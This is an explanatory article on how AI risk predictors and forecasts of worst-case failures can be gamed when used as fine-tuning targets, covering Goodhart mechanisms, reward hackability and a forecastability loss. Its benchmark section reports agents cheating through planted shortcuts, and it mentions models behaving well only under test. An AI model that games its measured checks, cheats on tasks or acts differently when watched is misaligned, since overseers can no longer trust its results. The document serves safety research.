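# Gaming of Risk Predictors Used as Training Targets, and Regularisation Against It

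## Risk predictors, training targets and proxy gaming

In AI safety, a risk predictor is a model or formula that estimates how dangerous an AI system is from limited evidence. Some predictors are classifiers that rate a model's outputs for harm. Others are forecasts that extrapolate from the model's results on a modest set of test inputs to the worst failure among the far larger number that users will send. Developers need such estimates because some failures are too rare to observe before deployment. A typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). In an example from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), one prompt in a hundred million gets a chat model to do what it ought to refuse. An evaluation of a million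 prompts will probably miss this failure, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred that trigger it.

A developer can use the predictor's score to decide whether to release the model. The developer can also train the model to improve the score, but the score may then improve while the risk stays the same or grows.

### From a risk score to a training target

A risk score is a continuous number for how close a model comes to failing on one input, with higher numbers meaning more risk. When failures are rare, it gives more information than a yes-or-no check of whether a single output contains dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues base their score on a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, an evaluator who samples one reply will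 probably miss the risk, but the elicitation probability of 0.001 captures it. Jones and colleagues found many queries with small but non-zero probabilities, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that seemed not to work.

Even a good risk score is only a proxy for harm. To measure whether a model would explain how to make chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a telltale keyword within that sentence, and the share of sampled replies in which the keyword appeared anywhere. They describe all three as proxies. The keyword can appear in a warning and be missing from a harmful reply.

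A model's true risk is the harm it would do in actual use, and its predicted risk is the risk that a predictor assigns to it. When the predictor only informs a decision, its mistakes don't change the model. They can change it when the developer fine-tunes the model on the predictor's output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model in small steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters to improve a chosen quantity. If that quantity comes from a risk predictor and the developer optimises it for safety, it is a safety target. Fine-tuning can then improve the safety target by exploiting the predictor's mistakes as well as by lowering the true risk.

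Two safety targets need separating, because people easily run them together. One is the predicted risk itself, which training tries to lower. The other is the forecast error: the forecast of the highest risk score minus the highest score observed, which training tries to bring to zero. A negative error means that the forecast was too low. The forecast comes from a small fit set of evaluation inputs, and the check comes from a much larger deployment set that stands for real use. Take as the risk score the probability that a model leaks a secret password, with invented numbers:

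- Model A: forecast of the worst leak probability 60%, worst observed 60%. The forecast error is zero and the model is dangerous.
- Model B: forecast 1%, worst observed 40%. The predicted risk is low and wrong, by 39 percentage points.

Model A is in one respect the better case, because its developer knows not to release it. Jones and colleagues single out underestimates, like the one for model B, because they give developers a false sense of security. The argument for training on forecast error is that a model is easier to handle when its worst behaviour can be foreseen. But a more accurate forecast does not guarantee a safer model, or vice versa. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a forecast can be accurate even when the highest scores are high. Safety training that lowers every score by the same factor can also leave the forecast as prone to underestimation as before.

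### What counts as proxy gaming

Proxy gaming means improving a measured quantity without improving the goal it was meant to indicate. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the way optimisers and adversaries exploit imperfect objectives. In one of its examples, an AI agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. The paper argues that if one neural network learns to estimate what people value and another is tasked with maximising that estimate, the second network has an incentive to find errors in the estimate.

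Not every wrong prediction is gaming, and a little bookkeeping helps to tell the cases apart. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy. For risk, the equivalent is

gap = true risk − predicted risk

and therefore, over any stretch of training,

change in true risk = change in predicted risk + change in gap.

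Suppose a classifier predicts that 10% of a model's replies are harmful, and the true rate is 12%. The two-point gap is ordinary prediction error that existed before any optimisation. The developer then trains the model against the classifier until the predicted rate falls to 4%. If the true rate has fallen to 6%, the gap is still two points and the whole reduction is real. If the true rate is still 12%, the gap has grown by the full six points that the prediction fell, and the apparent gain is all gaming. Real cases will often be a mixture. For example, if the true rate were 9%, half of the apparent gain would be real. The developer sees only the predicted rate, which is 4% in every one of these cases.

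Usage varies on whether performance on the true objective must get worse. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation makes it worse. Proxy gaming is broader and includes the milder case in which the true risk merely fails to improve. The milder case is still a safety problem, because a developer who believes the risk has fallen may relax other precautions.

When forecast error is the training target, what counts as gaming depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants only an accurate forecast gets one even if the model becomes more dangerous in training, but hardly any developer wants only that. The risk score can also fail as a target. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a score based only on the first token (word or word fragment) of a reply might lower the score by leaking the password later in the reply, though they found no such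 leaks when they checked longer replies from the trained models.

### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure degrades once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

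*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. Selecting for a good score also selects for errors that happen to improve the score. A laboratory that trains fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk will tend to pick a version whose risk the predictor underestimates. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. If the goal is also normally distributed, and the noise has mean zero and the same variance as the goal, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is noise and half is real, so selection is still useful. They hold that this effect occurs with any inexact measure.

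*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. That relationship may have been a simplification that worked well enough on ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently in extreme ones. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A harm classifier trained on plain English prose may be accurate on plain English but nearly useless on harmful content in an odd format or a cipher, so training a model against its classifications could shift the model's outputs towards odd formats. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in language models, where strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

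*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and breaks its link to the goal. Jones and colleagues used their keyword check only to measure. If a developer trained a model never to write the keyword, the score would fall to zero, but the model could still give the same instructions using a synonym.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Volkswagen designed cars to get past emissions monitors. The AI counterpart would be a model that recognises a safety test and behaves well only during the test.

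Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together. Distinguishing the mechanisms is still useful because their remedies differ. A more precise predictor shrinks the regressional effect, but precision on ordinary text may do little for a classifier that fails on ciphers and nothing about a model that can recognise the test. Gaming also does not require a scheming model, since training by small parameter adjustments has no goals of its own but can still produce extremal and causal failures.

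### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the question of whether a developer could find a proxy that training cannot game, for agents that learn from rewards. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A proxy and a true objective are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true objective. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy in the set that does better on the proxy never lowers the true objective.

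In one example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns one point on the proxy and one from the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing on the proxy and two points from the owner.

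Any finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable pair in which the proxy and the true objective rank the policies differently and neither is constant. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy that chooses its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks nothing. The reason is roughly geometric. An agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a direction in the space of those frequencies along which reward rises. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and randomised policies make that small change possible.

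The definition applies directly to risk. A predictor is hackable if training could reach two models of which the truly riskier one gets the lower predicted risk. The theorem applies less widely because it requires a weighted sum. An average harm rate can have this form, but the highest risk score among a billion inputs does not. A predictor also counts as hackable if even one such pair of models exists, however small the step from the safer model to the riskier one and however unlikely training is to take it. Skalse and colleagues say that their conservative definitions weaken their practical conclusion. Safety targets may therefore still be useful, but a developer can rarely rule out gaming just by inspecting the target.

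### Gaming by current agents

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine current agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, cheat in ten categories of work. Most of the test environments make clear that the user expects honest work and contain a planted clue that leads to a shortcut. In one, the agent must locate a photograph from visual clues, and the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. An agent that tries to read the file is counted as cheating, but one that only notices the pointer is not. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

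These figures depend a good deal on the circumstances. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of tedious computation and in none of the software tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 went from 41.6% to 96.6%, averaged over nine of the categories, when the researchers replaced Meta's own software harness with a general one. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. Another benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, also shows large differences between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios. None of these tests trains a model against a risk predictor, so they are relevant to safety targets only indirectly, as evidence that agents still pursue the measured result when they can get it dishonestly.

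### Restricting and checking the training

A developer who suspects that its target is hackable can limit how far training goes. A regulariser is a term or rule added to training that restricts how the model may change. The usual one penalises distance from a reference model, the model as it was before the training in question, and measures that distance by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. If a reply's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, that reply alone contributes 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective for training on human preferences, which maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For predicted risk the signs turn round, and training minimises

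expected predicted risk + β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The geometric argument above still applies in a small neighbourhood of the reference model, so such a penalty does not make a hackable target unhackable. What it can do is limit the damage.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or outputs used to build or test a predictor and those it is applied to later. Jones and colleagues distinguish it from the problem of scale, since an evaluation can miss failures because users send different kinds of queries or because they send far more of the same kind. Fine-tuning also causes distribution shift, because a classifier trained on the original model's replies must then rate the fine-tuned model's.

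Held-out evaluation tests the trained model on material that the developer used neither for training nor for choosing between trained models. For example, Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model to protect 33 passwords and tested it on 7 others. Such a test can reveal improvements that are limited to the training examples. It cannot reveal a flaw in the risk score if the developer uses the same score to grade the results, so they also recommend measurements that were not used in training.

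## How a forecast of the worst failures becomes a training loss

To train on forecast error, a developer needs a forecast that can be recomputed quickly at every training step and that changes smoothly as the model changes. The forecast of Jones and colleagues meets both conditions because it is a straight line through the ten highest risk scores in the fit set.

### The straight-line forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability, p, among n deployment inputs. They assume that these inputs come from the same distribution as the evaluation inputs, and their forecast is the level of p that one input in n exceeds. For 10,000 inputs, this is the threshold of the top 0.01%.

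Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate directly, because they can span many orders of magnitude and a straight line through them would soon pass 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a risk score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is zero when p is about 0.37, falls without limit as p approaches 0 and rises without limit as p approaches 1. The reverse conversion is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), so any forecast of ψ, however high, corresponds to a valid probability.

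The next step is to estimate how rare each high score is. Let S(ψ) be the share of all inputs that score above ψ. Nobody knows S exactly, but a score's rank in the fit set gives an estimate: for the i-th highest of M scores, S is about i/(M + 1). (Jones and colleagues do not state this rule. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from one of their plots.) With 99 fit inputs, the highest score counts as one in 100 and the tenth highest as one in 10. Ordinary least squares then fits the line

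log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast for n inputs:

forecast of ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose a developer scores 99 inputs and the fitted line passes through ψ = −2 at one input in 10 and ψ = −1 at one in 100. Then a is about −2.30, b is about −6.91, and the score rises by one point for each tenfold increase in rarity.

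| Share of inputs with a higher score | ψ on the line | Probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −2 | 0.0006 | fit set |
| 1 in 100 | −1 | 0.07 | fit set |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.37 | extrapolation |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.69 | extrapolation |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.87 | extrapolation |

The worst input in this evaluation makes the model fail about 7% of the time, so a developer who sampled one reply per input would probably have seen no failures. But the forecast is that the worst of 10,000 inputs will make the model fail more than half the time.

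Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is very nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel type applies here by analogy with the training of language models, where the average prediction loss (the negative log-probability of the correct text) falls as a power law in the amount of training. Picking the worst of n inputs is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst input may fall as a power law in n, which is equivalent to a straight line in ψ. In the example, −log p shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time n grows tenfold. The analogy proves little by itself, and the main evidence for the line is how well it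 has predicted.

### How accurate the forecast is

In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

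They compared the line with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, including the unremarkable ones. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, and its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for the line. Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

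An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large for a method that is usually within one. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude missed by at least 3.5 on average. Most of the probabilities in this test were tiny because the target was one exact harmful sentence, and the average errors were below 0.02 in absolute terms.

In a smaller test, closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast. When no evaluation query had a probability above 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases. In a third test, the inputs were system prompts (standing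 instructions that set up a model for an application), and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average absolute error was 0.05, and the forecasts were too low in 24% of cases.

The forecast is too high more often than too low. Jones and colleagues treat this as a bias to remove, though a cautious developer might welcome it, and they observe that the overestimate grows with the length of the extrapolation. They also acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which inputs were in the evaluation. None of their tests extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires six.

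### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. One is a log-linear tail, meaning that log S stays nearly linear in the score out to scores as rare as that of the worst deployment input. This assumption fails for normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded distributions, though log S can be close enough to linear over a short range.

The other assumption is that the fit set is representative, meaning that it includes the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. Random sampling from the right distribution does not guarantee this. Suppose that in the example above, one input in 1,000 is a kind of jailbreak that makes the model fail 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score of about 3. There is a 91% chance that the 99 fit inputs contain no such jailbreak, while 10,000 deployment inputs contain about ten. If the fit set contains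 none, the line is fitted only to ordinary inputs and still forecasts a worst case of 69%, when the true worst case is at least 95%.

To see how much each assumption matters, Schwarzer and Niekum break the forecast error into parts. Their unit of rarity is depth, defined as −log S, so that one input in 100 lies at depth 4.6 and one in 10,000 at depth 9.2. Plotting score against depth gives a curve, which is a straight line if the tail is log-linear. Its slope in the example is 0.43 points of score per unit of depth. For the highest deployment score,

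forecast error ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The *rank term* is sampling noise that would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 99 scores as a one-in-100 event, but by luck it may be a one-in-50 or one-in-500 event, and the highest deployment score varies in the same way. The rank term equals the slope of the curve at the edge of the fit set times a random number ξ. The distribution of ξ is the same for every model, and it depends on how many scores the line is fitted to, the ratio of deployment inputs to fit inputs, and the rule that assigns a rarity to each rank.

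The average of ξ is usually above zero. The highest fit scores are on average rarer than the i/(M + 1) rule gives, especially the very highest, so the line rises too fast and the forecast comes out too high. For ten scores and a large fit set, ξ averages 0.8 when the deployment set is ten times the size of the fit set, 1.5 when it is a hundred times and 2.3 when it is a thousand times. Simulations with a million trials closely matched these values. In the worked example, a bias of 1.5 times the slope would put the forecast about 0.66 points too high on average. Jones and colleagues had also observed an upward bias that grows with the length of the extrapolation.

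Other rules for assigning rarities can bring the average of ξ to zero, but they cannot remove its scatter, which matters more. With 44 fit inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the mean square of ξ is 10.4, of which the bias accounts for only 1.0. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that no forecast made from the ten highest scores that shifts and rescales with them, as the line does, could cut the mean square by much more than half.

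The *curvature term* comes from the bend in the curve at the edge of the fit set. Extending the curve in a straight line makes the forecast too high if scores rise more and more slowly with depth, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The *occupancy term* arises when the deployment set contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the fit set lacks. It is the worst rare input's score minus the worst ordinary input's score, roughly two points in the jailbreak example. It can only bias the forecast downwards.

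Training can change the curvature and occupancy terms because they depend on the shape of the model's own risk scores. It cannot change the distribution of ξ, but it can shrink the rank term by compressing the scores, which lowers the slope. The formula is an approximation that omits a remainder. It improves as the fit set grows, but for Pareto and bounded tails the remainder stays as large as the rank term, however large the fit set is.

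### Underestimates on real prompts

Jones and colleagues tested the forecast on queries that a language model had written to a template, which may be more alike than real users' inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with a word from a list of offensive terms. They measured Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, with no trend by model size.

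One illustration uses the smallest Qwen3 model, with 250 fit prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts. The highest probability of an offensive opening in the deployment set was about 3%, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). This set was chosen for its large error, so the error is larger than typical.

All eleven forecasts were underestimates, compared with the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported. The rank term pushes towards overestimates at most sizes, so the likely causes are curvature and occupancy. Real prompts cover many topics, and a small sample can easily miss the kind that provokes the worst replies. However, the evidence comes from only one dataset and one mild form of misbehaviour. The eleven models are also not independent trials, because they belong to two families and the prompts come from the same source.

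### Changing the model instead of the forecaster

A better forecaster can remove only some of the error in a poor forecast, as the three terms show. A different rule for assigning rarities corrects the average of the rank term. Fitting the line to more scores often reduces the noise, but requires the curve to be straight over a wider range. A more flexible formula for the tail can allow for curvature. Calibration, which multiplies each forecast by one constant and adds another, removes errors that recur in the same form across sets of inputs. None of these changes can show whether a jailbreak missing from the fit set will appear in deployment.

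Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that has only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. A developer could oversample inputs that are likely to cause failures, but provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in an evaluation. A developer could also add a large safety margin to every forecast, but this would reject many acceptable models. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose fine-tuning the model, rather than changing the forecaster, until its rare scores can be predicted from its common ones.

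The idea of training a system so that an evaluation of it becomes accurate has a precursor in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to maximise

expected return − β × evaluation error.

The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The evaluation error is the mean squared difference between the agent's true expected return from a starting situation and an evaluator's estimate of it. The number β sets how much return the developer will give up for a more accurate estimate.

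Their evaluator runs the agent through a few short scenarios, and a neural network predicts from the results how well the agent will do from other starting points. Most of the experiments used five scenarios of 10 or 25 steps each, which added less than 1% to the agent's interaction with its environment.

With a fixed evaluator, better evaluation has a price. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that raising β never increases the evaluation error of the best policy and never increases its return either. The proof is short. Let policy 1 be the best for β₁ and policy 2 the best for a larger β₂. Each does at least as well as the other on its own objective:

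return₁ − β₁ × error₁ ≥ return₂ − β₁ × error₂

return₂ − β₂ × error₂ ≥ return₁ − β₂ × error₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(error₂ − error₁) ≤ 0, so policy 2 has no more error than policy 1. The first inequality then implies that policy 2 has no more return. The same argument holds whenever a developer maximises some goal minus a weighted penalty, so it also applies to a penalty on the error of a straight-line forecast. However, it applies only to the exact optimum, and a real training run may stop far from there and improve both return and error.

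Deshmukh and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained agents against a frozen evaluator in three simple video games. As β rose, both the evaluation error and the return fell. The agent could reduce the error only by moving towards behaviour that the evaluator happened to predict well, even if other behaviour would have produced a higher return. They then trained the evaluator alongside the agent. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, in each round they updated the evaluator on data from recent versions of the agent, then updated the agent against the new evaluator. Returns stayed close to those of ordinary training, and the error generally remained low.

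On two of three simulated robot tasks, this evaluator had a lower average error than the best standard method tested for estimating an agent's return from logged data (4.2 against 5.3, and 13.9 against 35.3). On the third, its error was slightly higher, at 16.5 against 15.8. The agents' returns were within 0.1% of those from ordinary training, or better.

The improvement in these comparisons could come from an agent that is easier to evaluate, an evaluator that has adapted to the agent, or both. A navigation task in the same paper helps separate the two causes. The best standard method had an average error of 2.11 on an ordinary agent and 1.97 on the evaluation-aware agent, while the co-trained evaluator reached 1.65. Another standard method did slightly worse on the evaluation-aware agent than on the ordinary one. Most of the improvement in this task therefore seems to have come from the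 evaluator.

Schwarzer and Niekum apply the same idea to the highest risk scores instead of the average return, and replace the learned evaluator with the fixed straight line. The line is simple enough to audit, and because it never adapts, any improvement in the forecast has to come from the model. They leave training with a learned forecaster to future work.

### The forecastability loss

Training uses many sets of inputs. In the experiment with secret passwords, each set contains 935 prompts that try to extract one particular password. At every training step, the program randomly splits a set into a fit set of 44 prompts and a deployment set of 891. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the fit set and compares the line with the highest scores in the deployment set. This mimics the situation a developer will later face with a new password, when only a small fit set is available.

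A single deployment set can check the forecast at many sizes. The highest of N deployment scores tests the forecast for N inputs, the second highest tests it for about N/2, and the j-th highest tests it for about N/j. The forecastability loss adds up the squared errors:

L = Σ w_j × (forecast_j − observed_j)².

Here observed_j is the j-th highest deployment score, and forecast_j is the line's value at the same rarity, j/(N + 1). The sum covers only the ranks rarer than anything in the fit set. With 99 fit inputs and 9,999 deployment inputs, these are the top 99 ranks. Suppose the ten highest deployment scores belong to the rare jailbreaks described above and all equal 3. The line's value is 1 at the first rank, so the error is −2 and its square is 4. By the tenth rank it has fallen to 0, so the error is −3 and its square is 9.

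The weights w_j encode a view about how large the deployment will be. Schwarzer and Niekum give equal weight to each order of magnitude of deployment size beyond the fit set. If K is the number of ranks in the sum, then

w_j = log[min(j + ½, K) / max(j − ½, 1)] / log K.

In the example with 99 ranks, the ten highest scores get 51% of the weight and the other 89 get 49%, because each group covers about one factor of ten in deployment size. Equal weights would give the top ten 10% and concentrate the loss on ranks close to the fit set, where extrapolation is easiest. Treating every deployment size up to N as equally likely would give the top ten about 95%. A developer who knows the deployment size in advance can put all the weight on the matching rank.

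The loss penalises an overestimate as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, even though overestimates are the safer mistake. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a developer cannot rely on accidental overestimates as a safety margin, because their size depends on the tail's shape and on the sizes of the two sets. They recommend adding a deliberate margin to an accurate forecast instead. For language models, they compute the errors in log-probability instead of ψ because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

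Fine-tuning on this loss is possible because each part of it responds smoothly to the model's parameters. The parameters determine the risk scores, and the slope and intercept of the line are explicit formulas in the ten highest fit scores. Writing e_j for forecast_j − observed_j and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters,

∇L = 2 Σ w_j × e_j × (∇forecast_j − ∇observed_j).

If the forecast is too low at some rank, e_j is negative, and a training step down this gradient tends to raise the forecast and lower the observed score. The gradient therefore changes both the fit scores that determine the line and the deployment scores that the line is supposed to predict.

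The fresh random split at every step is meant to prevent overfitting. When Schwarzer and Niekum kept the same split throughout, training raised the scores of the prompts in the fit set and left those in the deployment set unchanged. The loss on held-out sets was orders of magnitude higher than the loss on the training sets. With fresh splits, a prompt is in the fit set at some steps and in the deployment set at others, so raising its score should no longer reduce the loss on average.

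Rescoring all 935 prompts at every step would be slow, and the loss needs only the highest scores. The program therefore rescores the whole set every five steps and, in between, rescores only the 296 prompts that scored highest. A random split can put at most 44 of these in the fit set, so at least 252 remain for the deployment side, far more than the loss uses. In about 7% of splits, the fit set contains fewer than ten of the 296, and the program then rescores the remaining fit prompts as well.

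The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. To train a model to be predictable from 44 prompts, the developer needs scores for hundreds of other prompts in every training set, so the method saves no data when there is only one forecast to make. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small fit sets, for instance when new kinds of task keep arriving during deployment.

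The loss also contains no term for the risk itself. In the example, where the line's value is 1 and the highest deployment score is 3, training can close the gap by lowering that score or by making the model riskier on ordinary prompts until the line reaches 3.

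## How the forecast error can fall while the risk does not

In a milder version of that gap, the line through the fit scores still gives ψ = 1 for the worst of 10,000 inputs, a leak probability of 69%, but the highest score in the deployment set is 2, a probability of 87%. The forecast error is −1 and its square is 1. For simplicity, assume that the loss counts only this rank and that the line passes through just two fit scores, the highest at −1 and the tenth highest at −2.

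### Moving the line instead of the worst case

For each tenfold step in rarity, the line rises by the difference between the two fit scores. The forecast for 10,000 inputs lies two such steps beyond the highest fit score, so

forecast = highest + 2 × (highest − tenth) = 3 × highest − 2 × tenth.

If training raises the highest fit score from −1 to −2/3, the forecast becomes 2 and the loss falls to zero. The model still leaks the password 87% of the time on the worst deployment input, and it now leaks it 14% of the time on an ordinary input, up from 7%. If the line were fitted to all ten scores, the highest score would have to rise slightly further, to about −0.58.

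Training can also steepen the line by lowering the score at its other end. Lowering the tenth score from −2 to −2.5 also gives a forecast of 2. This makes one input safer and leaves the others, including the worst case, unchanged. A rule that only stopped training from raising scores would allow this.

Small changes in the fit scores can change the extrapolated forecast a lot, so gradient descent will tend to reduce the error by moving the line. Suppose that training could move each score separately. For each point that a small step took off the worst deployment score, it would add three points to the highest fit score and take two off the tenth. The forecast would then rise by 13 points while the worst score fell by one, so only 7% of the reduction in error would come from lower worst-case risk. With all ten fit scores in the line, the share is about 11%. Real scores depend on the same model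 parameters and do not move separately, so these percentages are only a guide to which way the loss pushes.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the same thing can happen when the forecast is too high. If the forecast is 1 and the worst deployment score is 0, training can close the gap by raising the worst score to 1, which increases the leak probability from 37% to 69%.

### Raising every score

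If training lowers every score by 3, the forecast in the example falls from 1 to −2 and the worst score falls from 2 to −1, so the error is still −1. If training instead raises every score by 3, the forecast is 4, the worst score is 5 and the error is again −1. A loss measured in ψ is therefore the same for a safe model and a dangerous one if their scores have the same spacing.

Measuring the error in log-probability, as Schwarzer and Niekum do for language models, makes the problem worse in one respect, because a training loss based on that error rewards higher risk. Since log p = −exp(−ψ), adding a constant c to every score ψ multiplies the log-probability error by exp(−c). Raising every score by 3 divides the error by about 20 and the squared error by about 400, and lowering every score by 3 multiplies them by the same factors. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that a given misfit in ψ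 produces a larger log-probability error when the scores are low.

In the extreme case, a model fails on almost everything. When the forecast and the worst case are both close to 1, the maximum probability, the error must be small. Schwarzer and Niekum describe this as a degenerate solution to their loss, in which the model "leaks broadly" and the forecast is accurate because the scores have reached their maximum.

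Untrained models already show the effect. On similar sets of password prompts, the worst prompt had an average leak probability of about 0.07 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 0.66 for the 8-billion one. The squared forecast error, in squared orders of magnitude, was 3.08 for the smaller model and 1.18 for the larger. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the larger model's lower error to how often it gave the password away, since a small fit set then often contains prompts whose leak probability is already near the maximum.

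They also tried a forecaster that ignores the fit set and always predicts that a leak is certain, on a hardened version of the game with stricter instructions to the model and new adversarial prompts. This constant forecast had a squared error of 0.017 for the smallest model and 0.009 for the 4-billion-parameter one, while the straight line missed by about four to six orders of magnitude on average. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose passwords had withstood the adversarial prompts, the constant forecast's squared error was 195.6. So a forecast error can be tiny just because the worst case is nearly always certain failure.

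### Flattening the tail

The forecast error also shrinks when the scores move closer together. Suppose that training reduces every score's distance from the worst score to a tenth of what it was:

new score = 2 − (2 − old score)/10.

The two fit scores move from −2 and −1 to 1.6 and 1.7, so the forecast is 1.9. The error is −0.1, and the squared error has fallen to a hundredth of its earlier value. But on the input that scored −2, the model used to leak the password 0.06% of the time and now leaks it 82% of the time. The worst case has not changed, and ordinary inputs are now almost as bad as the worst one.

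Training can also flatten the tail by lowering every score above −2 to a tenth of its previous distance from −2. The scores used for the fit are then −2 and −1.9, the forecast is −1.7 and the worst score is −1.6. The error is again −0.1, but the worst leak probability is 0.7%.

| Change to the scores | Forecast of ψ | Worst ψ | Error in ψ | Error in log p | Worst leak probability | Leak probability of the highest fit input |
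|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.23 | 87% | 7% |
| Highest fit score raised to −2/3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 87% | 14% |
| All lowered by 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −4.67 | 7% | almost 0 |
| All raised by 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 | −0.012 | 99% | 87% |
| Flattened towards the worst score | 1.9 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.014 | 87% | 83% |
| Flattened from above | −1.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.52 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The harmful flattening and the beneficial one have exactly the same loss in ψ, but in log-probability the harmful one has a much smaller error and the beneficial one has a larger error than before training. Flattening from above would have to be nearly thirtyfold to bring the log-probability error below its starting value. This is achievable, since Schwarzer and Niekum's main method, which uses a rule that discourages increases in risk, lowered and compressed the whole tail much further.

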